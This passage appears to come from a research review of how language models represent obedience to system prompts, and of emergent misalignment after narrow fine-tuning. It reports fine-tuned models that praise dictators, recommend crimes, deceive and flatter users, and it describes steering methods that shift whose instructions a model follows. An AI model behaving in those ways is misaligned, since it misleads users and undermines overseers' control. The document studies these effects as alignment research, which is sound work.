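| | Gap between the two outcomes | Standard deviation from other causes | Accuracy as a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, used later | 2 | 2 | 69% |
| Second number, ignored later | 0.4 | 0.1 | 98% |

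The difference of averages is (2, 0.4). The corrected method divides each entry by its variance, 4 and 0.01, and gives (0.5, 40), which points almost entirely along the second number. Steering by seven units in that direction would raise the first number by only 0.09 and leave the decision unchanged, while steering by the same amount along the plain difference would raise the first number by 6.9. The plain difference would therefore give the researcher much better control, even though it is the less accurate probe.

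Nobody has shown that this happened inside Llama. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not report steering along the plain difference of averages, the obvious comparison. Steering along a direction can also fail for other reasons, such as disturbing so much else that the model starts to refuse or repeat itself, and the best-separating direction caused both problems.

### What the average direction controls

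The average of the four directions worked, although each one alone had little effect. The four may share a general signal for following the system, which averaging would preserve while reducing the parts unique to each direction to a quarter of their size. Or each direction may work only for its own conflict, so that the average combines four separate controls. The scores for single directions fit this second explanation too, because the tests covered all four conflicts. A direction that always made the model follow the system in its own conflict, and never in the others, would score 0.25.

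Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the average only on the four conflicts used to calculate it. Testing it on another conflict would distinguish these explanations.

Swapping the system and user instructions gives a partial answer. When the system instruction was to use plain English and the user's was to use JSON, steering made the model follow the system instruction 85 per cent of the time. With the instructions swapped, steering hardly helped, so the direction may have encouraged plain English regardless of who requested it. The conflict over tense was similarly one-sided. Steering worked in both arrangements of the other two conflicts, over list styles and greetings, which a preference for one format can't explain. The average direction therefore seems to contain some information about who gave the instruction, mixed with preferences about form.

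Steering also damaged some answers that counted as successes. In one, the steered model began an explanation of photosynthesis with "Hello", as the system instruction required, but then claimed that it couldn't engage in conversation. In another, the system instruction called for the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model switched to the future tense and told the user that they would never find a bargain again. The checking program accepted this answer because it mainly checked for the absence of past-tense verbs.

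### The chief executive and the system prompt

A system prompt has authority because of where it appears, whereas a person's authority usually depends on who they are. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared these two kinds of authority in Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompts put one instruction in the system prompt and a conflicting one in the user's message. Others put both in the user's message and attributed them to parties of different standing: a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

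Zeng measured how much each instruction contributed, through the attention heads, to the score of the answer's first word. The instruction with priority contributed at least as much as its rival in 71 per cent of cases when it came from a majority, the socially stronger party, but in only 6.5 per cent when it came from the system prompt. Yet the two instructions pushed the word's score in opposite directions more often in conflicts between system and user (26 per cent of cases) than in social conflicts (16 per cent). Zeng interprets this as better detection of the conflict but worse resolution. That is possible, but opposing effects on a single word are weak evidence that a network has detected a disagreement.

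Probes could predict which side would win in every setting. The probe directions for the three social conflicts were similar, while the direction for conflicts between system and user was nearly perpendicular to these. If obedience relied on one general representation of authority, the directions should have been more alike. But the prompts differed in layout, since only the system-user conflicts placed an instruction in the system prompt, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that even probes for the same decision can be nearly perpendicular. Zeng's result is therefore consistent with separate mechanisms for the two kinds of authority, but it doesn't establish that they exist.

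Zeng also tried to make the model treat the system prompt more like a majority. Zeng computed the steering vector by taking the average activation for prompts with a majority and a minority and subtracting the average for prompts with a system and a user. Zeng then asked the model for the capital of China, with one side demanding fewer than five words and the other more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer, whichever side had asked for the short one. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction, but this result could equally mean that the vector just makes answers shorter.

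There was little reason to expect this vector to increase obedience to the system, because it represents the difference between two kinds of prompt, including their layout, and not between following the system and ignoring it.

### Control without a concept of authority

The later study *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gained much more control by a different route. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens:

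output = sum of (attention to each token × that token's value vector)

The method first finds the attention heads through which the lower-priority instruction contributes more than the higher-priority one to the first word of the answer. It then changes the value vectors in those heads, which carry the information a head takes from each token. It multiplies the value vectors of the higher-priority instruction by a number above 1 and those of the lower-priority instruction by a number below 1.

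Compliance with the system rose from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent in a test of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 4.9 to 92 per cent in another test of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Adding a sentence that told the larger model to always follow the constraint raised its compliance only to 31.7 per cent. When the researchers used the method in reverse, strengthening the intern's instruction at the expense of the chief executive's, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the chief executive fell from 42 to 15 per cent.

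These results show that the models could carry out the system's instructions and only needed to give them more weight. They don't show where the network stores authority, because someone has to specify which instructions the method should prioritise. The method makes a model follow the system more often without teaching it who is in charge, and reversing the settings could make it follow the user instead.

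The method also chooses its heads separately for each prompt, so it doesn't identify a fixed set of parts. It does suggest that a good place to control obedience is where the two instructions compete for influence, which may not be where a probe best predicts which one the model will follow.

### Complying without reporting the rule

A network might also behave as an order requires without representing the order. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, using instructions that never mentioned the ban. In one version, the model imitated recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. In another, it was rewarded more for leaving out more of them.

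Agarwal then asked the model about 100 dishes that had not appeared in training. In one question, Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would use, and in another, which ones a professional chef would use. In a third, Agarwal asked it to list the ingredients it would use, then those a traditional chef would use but it would avoid.

| Measure | Before training | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
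|---|---|---|---|
| Own lists without any banned ingredient | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Chef's lists with at least one banned ingredient | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Compliance rose to about 90 per cent with training, while the model's score for reporting its rule fell from 0.48. The model had no rule to report before training, so the 0.48 shows only how often it happened to name these ingredients. The fall therefore doesn't show that the model lost knowledge of the rule as it learned to obey it.

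To report the ban, the model also has to write the words that training discouraged. The fall in the chef's lists suggests that the model learned not to write "butter" in almost any context. With this habit, a model would do badly on the third question even if it represented its rule perfectly. Questions that already contain the word, such as whether the model would use butter, would distinguish a model that doesn't represent the rule from one that only avoids writing the word.

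Agarwal also trained probes to predict from the activations which ingredients a recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8 per cent of the time, only 6.4 points better than always guessing the most common outcome for each ingredient. However, the probed model seems not to have learned the ban, because garlic was missing from only 19 per cent of the recipes in the probe data, whereas the trained models left out all five ingredients in more than 90 per cent of theirs. If so, the probes were predicting which dishes normally contain soy sauce or sugar, and their small gain over guessing is not evidence about how a network stores a learned rule.

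The model's own list of ingredients predicted its recipes better than the probes did, at 87.8 per cent. Agarwal concludes that the model can still use information about its constraints and fails only when asked to list them. But listing ingredients is nearly the same task as writing a recipe. A tendency to leave out butter would affect both, so their agreement doesn't require knowledge of a rule.

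Agarwal tried to teach the distinction by rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients when it spoke for itself and for including them when it described a chef. When one reward rose, the other fell, and the model ended up including the ingredients nearly everywhere. Obedience similarly requires a model to respond differently to the same words depending on whose words they are. Agarwal's result shows that rewarding the right behaviour in each setting may not be enough to teach this, though one failure with a small set of trainable weights doesn't show that it is hard to learn in general.

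By the definition used here, the successful training didn't produce obedience either, because nobody gave the model an order and it only acquired a habit that happens to match one. In the conflicts between system and user, by contrast, Llama had an explicit instruction it could carry out, but it usually followed the other party.

### How to tell whether obedience uses the concept

Since Yu, Balp-Straffon and Zeng all worked with post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, their methods would be fairly easy to combine. Researchers could add the authority direction from the moral scenes while the model processes conflicting instructions from the system and the user. If this increased compliance with the system, and adding the directions for care and sanctity did not, the model's obedience would probably draw on its moral concept of authority. If nothing changed, obedience might depend on something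 else, such as the markers that show where each message begins. Compliance would also stay the same if the direction represented only the topic of authority, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with directions from several sets of scenes.

A more precise experiment would vary who is in charge but keep the instruction the same. The model would read that Anna manages the bakery and Ben is a customer, or the reverse, and then read an instruction from Anna. Researchers would copy the activations that represent Anna's role from one version into the other. They would then ask the model who decides what is for sale and, in a separate test, check whether it follows Anna's instruction. If the copied activations changed both the answer and the behaviour, the two would depend on the same representation. If only the answer changed, the model would represent who is in charge, but that representation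 would not affect whom it obeys.

The conflicts also need higher stakes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose formatting rules because a computer can easily check them, and they leave open whether their results extend to moral or safety conflicts. A dispute over bullet points doesn't test the limits of authority, since any developer may ask for either style. Moral conflicts should include both orders that the system has a right to give and orders that it does not. For example, the system might legitimately forbid the model to reveal a delivery code that a customer asks for. An illegitimate order might be to tell a customer with an allergy that a cake contains no nuts when the recipe includes almonds.

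Either direction would protect the code, but one that merely strengthened the system prompt would make the model lie about the almonds, while one for obedience within the limits of authority would let it tell the truth. A computer could still check the answers by searching for the code and any mention of almonds. In some scenes, the system prompt should require an answer and the user should demand a refusal, so that a general tendency to refuse isn't mistaken for obedience. Researchers would calculate the direction from formatting conflicts and use it unchanged on the moral ones, where a preference for a particular format could not explain success.

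For a trained habit such as avoiding butter, the simplest test of obedience is to lift the ban. An obedient model would use butter again if the person who imposed the ban said it no longer applied, but not if a stranger said so.

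## Whether changing one behaviour changes others

If obedience is modular by effect, changing it through training or steering should leave honesty, tone and other traits unchanged. Most of the evidence on this uses harmful behaviour as a proxy for obedience. Researchers train a model to misbehave in one narrow way, then check how it behaves elsewhere. Other evidence concerns moral judgements that distort judgements of grammar and price.

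### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it affected 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a wider set of 48.

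Betley and others also trained models on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The spillover therefore seemed to depend on whether the code implied that its author meant harm.

The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not.

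Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each of its answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The same would follow from the pointer argument, but the result supports the argument only weakly, because thousands of scores can add up to a lot of information.

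### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining data. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might bring out misbehaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning.

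A feature can become more active without changing the model's behaviour, so the researchers tested each of the top 1,000 by steering the original model with it. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent. Subtracting these features from misaligned models reduced the models' misbehaviour.

The most effective of the ten features was active on pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added it to ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. The feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

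A small amount of good data reversed most of the change. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time. After the same number of training steps on correct health advice, the rate was 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after 180 steps.

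Of the two repaired models, the one trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on this unrelated subject had removed nearly all the side effects of the original habit but less of the habit itself, so the two are at least partly separable.

The toxic persona feature doesn't account for all the side effects either. Steering with it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. None of the fine-tuned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched the effect of any single feature.

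In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the misaligned models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active.

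Adding one feature to Gemma 3 made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. In the three other models, features that the researchers picked for their meaning made an average of 2.2 to 4.6 per cent of answers misaligned. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most did so in 0.2 per cent of answers or less. But only about a fifth of the hand-picked features had a clear effect, so a plausible label is a poor guide to what a feature does.

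### A subspace that existed before the training

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't easily show whether a feature made the broad change possible or resulted from it. Nadaf therefore looked for the relevant part of Qwen 2.5 14B before training any misaligned version.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. It then processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains, including code and sport, and kept the four main directions of difference for each domain.

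The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. Random subspaces would score about 0.0008 (4 ÷ 5,120), because the activations have 5,120 dimensions. The part that the four subspaces shared had an overlap of only 0.18 with a similar subspace for writing style, so it mostly represented something other than style.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, and in a separate experiment added it to the original model.

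| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at the highest dose within the set limit | 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. Removing the persona subspace from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only 36 per cent. The subspace therefore seems to matter more while the disposition is forming than afterwards, although removing it later may simply be a weaker intervention.

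The random subspace is an imperfect control. It had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but it may have carried much less of the model's activity, and removing a subspace that carries more activity would disturb the model more.

A more serious problem is that removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, on which its score fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf points out that both scores come from the same alignment scale, so a model that gives good answers everywhere can't give bad ones in the trained field. The experiment can't distinguish removing a tendency to misbehave from removing the ability to represent a bad character.

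That distinction matters for obedience because a novelist may legitimately ask a model for a convincing villain, and a model that can't write one is failing to follow an instruction. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a set of directions in the weights that the misaligned models shared. This reduced broad misalignment somewhat, but it also cut a measure of the model's ability to portray a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50. Preventing changes to random directions instead left that ability intact.

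### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

Soligo and others (2026), cited by Nadaf, found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that this comparison used measures of efficiency and stability.

A small calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice depends on two adjustable numbers:

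tendency = a + b × t

Here t is 1 if the question is about medicine and 0 otherwise. Both a and b start at 0, and every training example is a medical question for which the tendency should be 1. Gradient descent raises a and b equally, so it stops when each is 0.5. The model's tendency to give bad advice on every other subject is then 0.5.

The narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1, fits the training data equally well but requires a larger change in the weights, with squared changes that sum to 1 instead of 0.5. If there were three general quantities instead of one, each of the four numbers would be 0.25 and the tendency on other subjects would be 0.75.

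Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from risky financial advice. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the bad advice equally well. They tested only one model and one dataset, and every schedule may have led to the same solution.

The form of the training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues collected web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains or domination. Training on this human-written text did not make models coherently misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material produced coherently misaligned answers up to 10.8 per cent of the time. They suggest that the question-and-answer data efficiently links the assistant's role to a persona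 the model already has.

They couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing was responsible. Zhang and colleagues induced misalignment with chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site, which suggests the format was responsible. Even the highest-voted answers had some effect, though the most downvoted ones had more. Some of the change may therefore have little to do with bad content.

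### Entanglement or a shared switch

One explanation of emergent misalignment, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, is that ordinary training entangles behaviours. Adjusting weights to produce bad medical advice also changes whatever else those weights do. On the inference account, the bad examples are evidence about what kind of author is writing, and training shifts the model's compact representation of that author, which the model uses on every subject.

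Nadaf's main experiments support a compact shared part. A few directions that existed before harmful training were enough to produce the broad behaviour, and removing them during training prevented that behaviour. Three models that had learned bad advice in different fields also shifted in nearly the same direction (similarity 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random changes).

Other results from the same study fit the inference account less well. Nadaf calculated how much the first training step on each dataset would push the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push they shared. Harmless chat pushed slightly harder than either. After full training, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to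 5.2 per cent for those trained on insecure code. Betley and others had found the opposite order.

The activation directions that control the behaviour are hard to find in the weights. Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change along the persona directions, but it was only 0.3 per cent of the total, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment. After another edit, meant to stop the weights from writing to the persona subspace, about 97 per cent of the direction reappeared in that subspace. Nadaf tried only one way of translating the activation directions into weights, so a better one might work. So far, the evidence for modularity is much stronger for directions in the activations than for parameters.

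The two readings are partly compatible, because one compact part can link several behaviours. The persona subspace may be a fairly separable part if the concept of interest is the speaker's general character, but it also ties a single behaviour, such as giving honest medical advice, to many others.

Whether changing a model's obedience changes its other behaviours may depend on why it obeys. If it obeys because it is playing a conscientious assistant, strengthening that character to make it more obedient would probably affect its honesty and caution too. If obedience depends mainly on a mechanism that gives more weight to the right speaker's instructions, a developer might be able to adjust that mechanism without changing the character.

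### Doubts about the effect

Some apparent changes in alignment may reflect superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice no longer seemed to restore it. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again with risky advice.

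Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Nadaf replies that the difference in length came from the good answers Rao and colleagues had generated, not from the data that first produced the effect, so matching lengths removed the apparent immunity and not the misalignment. That reply seems right, but the result is still a reason for caution about claims of quick repair, because a model can appear to have recovered its good character when it has mostly learned to write longer answers.

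Rao and colleagues also found no stable internal sign of misalignment. An abrupt turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. This is weak evidence against the persona accounts, because it concerns how the weights moved during training, not the activations that steering alters.

Harmful training may instead damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four large models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times. After training on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the rating scale much more often. In GPT-4o, the share of these extreme ratings rose from 19 to 73 per cent, compared with 48 per cent after training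 on secure code.

The characters also became less consistent. A measure of answer stability across repetitions fell by 75 per cent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code. Most of this loss therefore came with fine-tuning of either kind, and without the secure version researchers would have blamed all of it on the harmful content. When answers varied, they usually moved by a single point after secure code but often by two or more after insecure code.

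A switch that only replaces a good character with a bad one does not easily explain these results, because it should leave the model able to play the other characters. In one of the models, activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after harmful training. Harmful training could both change the default character and reduce the differences between characters.

GPT-4o could still follow simple instructions after being trained on insecure code. Costa and Vicente gave it shuffled tables that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number beside a given letter. It answered all 300 questions correctly, although its average alignment score had fallen from 93 to 68 out of 100. The task was too easy to reveal a moderate loss of ability, but the result suggests that a model can take on a worse character without losing its basic ability to carry out instructions.

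### What a single score hides

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by the share of bad answers a model gives to a few open questions, which reveals little about what has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items. They applied it to eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For every model, they left out test items on the same subject as its training, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

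They express each change as a share of the room the behaviour had to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60 per cent of the relevant tests before fine-tuning and 77 per cent afterwards, the change is the rise divided by the largest rise possible, 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43. This makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a modest rise in a common behaviour look large. The table gives averages over the 13 sets for four of the models. Changes in refusal and capability are in percentage points.

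| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | Refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

Deception rose in all four models, but sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, hardly changed in the two Gemma models. If every behaviour were tied equally to every other, the behavioural profiles would look more alike. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code had become more discriminatory, but their average score on the usual questions was zero, so those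 questions did not detect the spillover.

Refusal changed by only a few points on average, and in different directions, so a model's readiness to refuse can stay fairly stable while other behaviours get worse. Rao and colleagues also found no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests.

Ministral had the largest increase in bad behaviour but also lost the most capability, so some of its wrong answers may have been mistakes rather than dishonesty. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set and used language models for scoring, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

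### When moral value distorts other judgements

Spillover can also exist before anyone fine-tunes a model. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the 68 sentences for morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

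In several open-weight models, ratings of grammar and morality were clearly correlated (0.46 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B). On a scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Morality did not affect grammar ratings in the large closed models, but it did affect some smaller closed models' estimates of what an object was worth.

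Moral content distorted ratings of grammar and price, but bad grammar and low prices had little effect on moral ratings. A researcher who tested only whether grammar affected moral ratings would have concluded that grammar and morality were separate.

Cho and colleagues then found a morality direction by subtracting average activations and intervened on it while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results in their checks, so they subtracted the component twice:

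h′ = h − 2(h · v)v

If the activation extends 3 units along the direction v, ordinary ablation reduces this to 0, while double ablation changes it to −3. In some middle layers of Qwen 2.5, the intervention brought grammar ratings closer to people's ratings. The correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

A mixture can therefore be undone without retraining, at least for a particular task. But this doesn't show that the network stores the two kinds of value separately, since reversing a signal can cancel a distortion without removing its source. Suppose a model's grammar reading is:

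grammar reading = g + 0.4 × (m₁ + m₂)

Here g is the true grammatical quality, and m₁ and m₂ are equal moral signals that enter before and after the layer where the researcher intervenes. Removing m₁ leaves the distortion from m₂, but reversing m₁ cancels m₂, so the reading becomes g. This would explain why the double version worked better, but nobody has shown that this happens in Qwen.

The repair also damaged the model's moral judgement, lowering the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. That is acceptable if the model is only checking grammar, but not if it has to judge grammar and morality at once. Similarly, if obedience training made a model flatter its users, a developer might counteract the flattery with a steering vector, but they would first have to notice the flattery and then check what else the vector had changed.

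Cho and colleagues suggest that the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread because the network's representations of different kinds of value already overlap. They found the overlap between moral value and the other two kinds in both pretrained and post-trained models, so post-training isn't needed to create it. They have not yet tested whether models with more overlap are more prone to emergent misalignment.

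### Controls for a test of obedience

To test whether changing obedience itself changes other behaviours, researchers would need training data in which only obedience varies. They could fine-tune copies of one model on bakery scenes, with answers matched for length and courtesy.

| Training set | What the assistant in the examples does |
|---|---|
| Obedience | Follows the manager's legitimate orders |
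| Habit | Does the same things when nobody has ordered them |
| Defiance | Ignores the manager's legitimate orders |
| Excused | Ignores the same orders because the owner has cancelled them |

Comparing the obedience version with the habit version would separate the effects of following an order from those of the act itself. In the defiance and excused versions, the assistant does the same thing but its conduct implies a different character, as with the insecure code and its educational version. If the defiance version made the model deceptive in other settings and the excused version did not, the spillover would probably come from the implied character.

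The tests should then use scenarios set in hospitals, ships and software companies, and measure honesty, flattery, courtesy, refusal and general ability separately. Refusal needs two scores, one for declining orders that nobody has the authority to give and one for wrongly declining legitimate orders. In a combined score, an improvement on one could cancel out an equal decline on the other. The researchers should also ask the model to write a defiant character, to check that it can still portray disobedience after becoming more obedient.

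Steering interventions should be compared when they increase obedience by the same amount. Suppose one vector raises obedience by 20 points and flattery by 8, while another raises them by 5 and 3. The second adds more flattery per point of obedience (0.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the first), even though it adds less flattery in total. Random directions used for comparison should match the obedience direction both in number and in how much of the model's activity they carry.

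A program should score obedience wherever possible, and separate judges should score the other traits, so that the results don't all depend on one scale. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the side effects vary by chance. The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a side effect must be to matter. If they set the limit at two percentage points but their measurements are only accurate to within five, finding no significant change would not show that obedience can be altered on its own.

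## Whether training can make the storage modular

If researchers can't find a separable part for obedience in a finished model, developers might be able to train a model that has one. How much they would need to change the training depends on how much separation ordinary training already produces. Nobody seems to have tried to train a separable part for obedience, so this section uses character traits, grammar tasks, knowledge of a subject, and cheating on tests as proxies.

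### What ordinary training produces

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) looked for modules using the weights alone, dividing networks, mostly image classifiers, into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Filan then tested whether each group mattered to the network's performance and whether its neurons responded to consistent features of the input. Some groups passed these tests and others did not, so finding a group in the weights is only weak evidence that it has its own function.

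Some structure may exist before training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a small Pythia model from scratch and used attribution patching after every step to find the top 1 per cent of neurons for each of 14 tasks. Two grammar tasks, which required matching a word such as "this" or "these" to regular or irregular nouns, shared 15.3 per cent of their top neurons before the first step, about 3.6 times a baseline from closely related tasks. The overlap then rose in two sudden jumps, reaching 53 to 61 per cent soon after step 80.

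Li and Li conclude that the inputs and the architecture largely shape the division between tasks before any learning. Their evidence is narrow because the two tasks have nearly identical prompts. Changing "this" to "these" would affect many of the same neurons in any network, even one with random weights. Physical reasoning tasks, which have less wording in common, shared hardly more neurons with one another than with tasks in other domains. Orders with similar wording might likewise share neurons before a network has learned anything about authority. Researchers who find this overlap in a trained model should check how much of it existed before training.

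Character traits also form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Unfinished models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character called Alex, who either had or lacked one of four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness or humour. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherently. The traits developed at different speeds, and steering towards humour still had only a weak effect at the end of pretraining.

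The early vectors also steered the finished, post-trained model, although most of the earliest vectors' content had changed by the end of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from that point was only about 0.3, so about 9 per cent of their squared length lay along the final direction. That is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it may be enough for steering. In a second model, Apertus 8B, vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how strongly the model expresses a trait but preserves the direction, and these results make the claim about direction too strong.

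None of the four traits is obedience. Sycophancy is the closest, but a sycophantic model agrees with whoever is speaking, whatever their authority. The study also measured only how steering changed the intended trait, not its other effects. The vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during pretraining, which suggests that the two traits may be partly entangled. If the concept of obedience forms equally early, a module added in post-training would come too late to contain the concept itself, but it could still contain the connection between the concept and the model's behaviour, which is all the pointer argument requires.

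### When separate neurons cost less

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when an efficient network should represent two variables in separate neurons. They assume that a neuron's activity can't be negative and that the network keeps its energy use low, where energy is the average squared activity plus a penalty on large weights. Each neuron therefore needs a bias, a constant just large enough to keep its activity from falling below zero.

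For example, suppose a layer has to record the speaker's standing, s₁, and the forcefulness of the message, s₂, each on a scale from −1 to 1. It could give each variable its own neuron:

s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1

Or it could mix the variables in both neurons:

0.71 × (s₁ + s₂) + b and 0.71 × (s₁ − s₂) + b

Later layers can recover both variables from either pair, and the weights are equally large overall. The combinations that occur determine which pair uses less energy. In each row of the table, the four possible messages are equally common.

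| Messages the layer receives | Smallest possible b | Energy with separate neurons | Energy with mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variables at 1 or −1, in every combination | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |
| One variable at 1 or −1, the other at 0 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, a person of the lowest standing sometimes speaks as mildly as possible, so both variables can reach their minimum together. Mixed neurons then need a large bias, which makes separate neurons more efficient. In the second row, the variables never reach an extreme together, and mixing is more efficient. The variables are uncorrelated in both rows, so correlation can't explain the difference.

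Dorrell and colleagues prove a general condition. For two variables measured from their means, and with signs chosen so that neither minimum is further from zero than the maximum, the best network uses separate neurons if the following holds for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂:

(minimum of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × mean of s₁s₂ > (w₁ × minimum of s₁)² + (w₂ × minimum of s₂)²

The condition holds whenever all the extreme combinations occur, even if some are rare. In one dataset, removing a single critical example changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones.

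The researchers proved this for simple linear networks that reconstruct their inputs, then tested whether similar patterns appeared in non-linear ones. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. The network used separate neurons for the two answers when the answers were independent and the researchers imposed the limits on activity and energy, but not when they removed those limits. Leaving out extreme combinations of region and position made neurons mix the two answers much more than leaving out combinations along the diagonal did.

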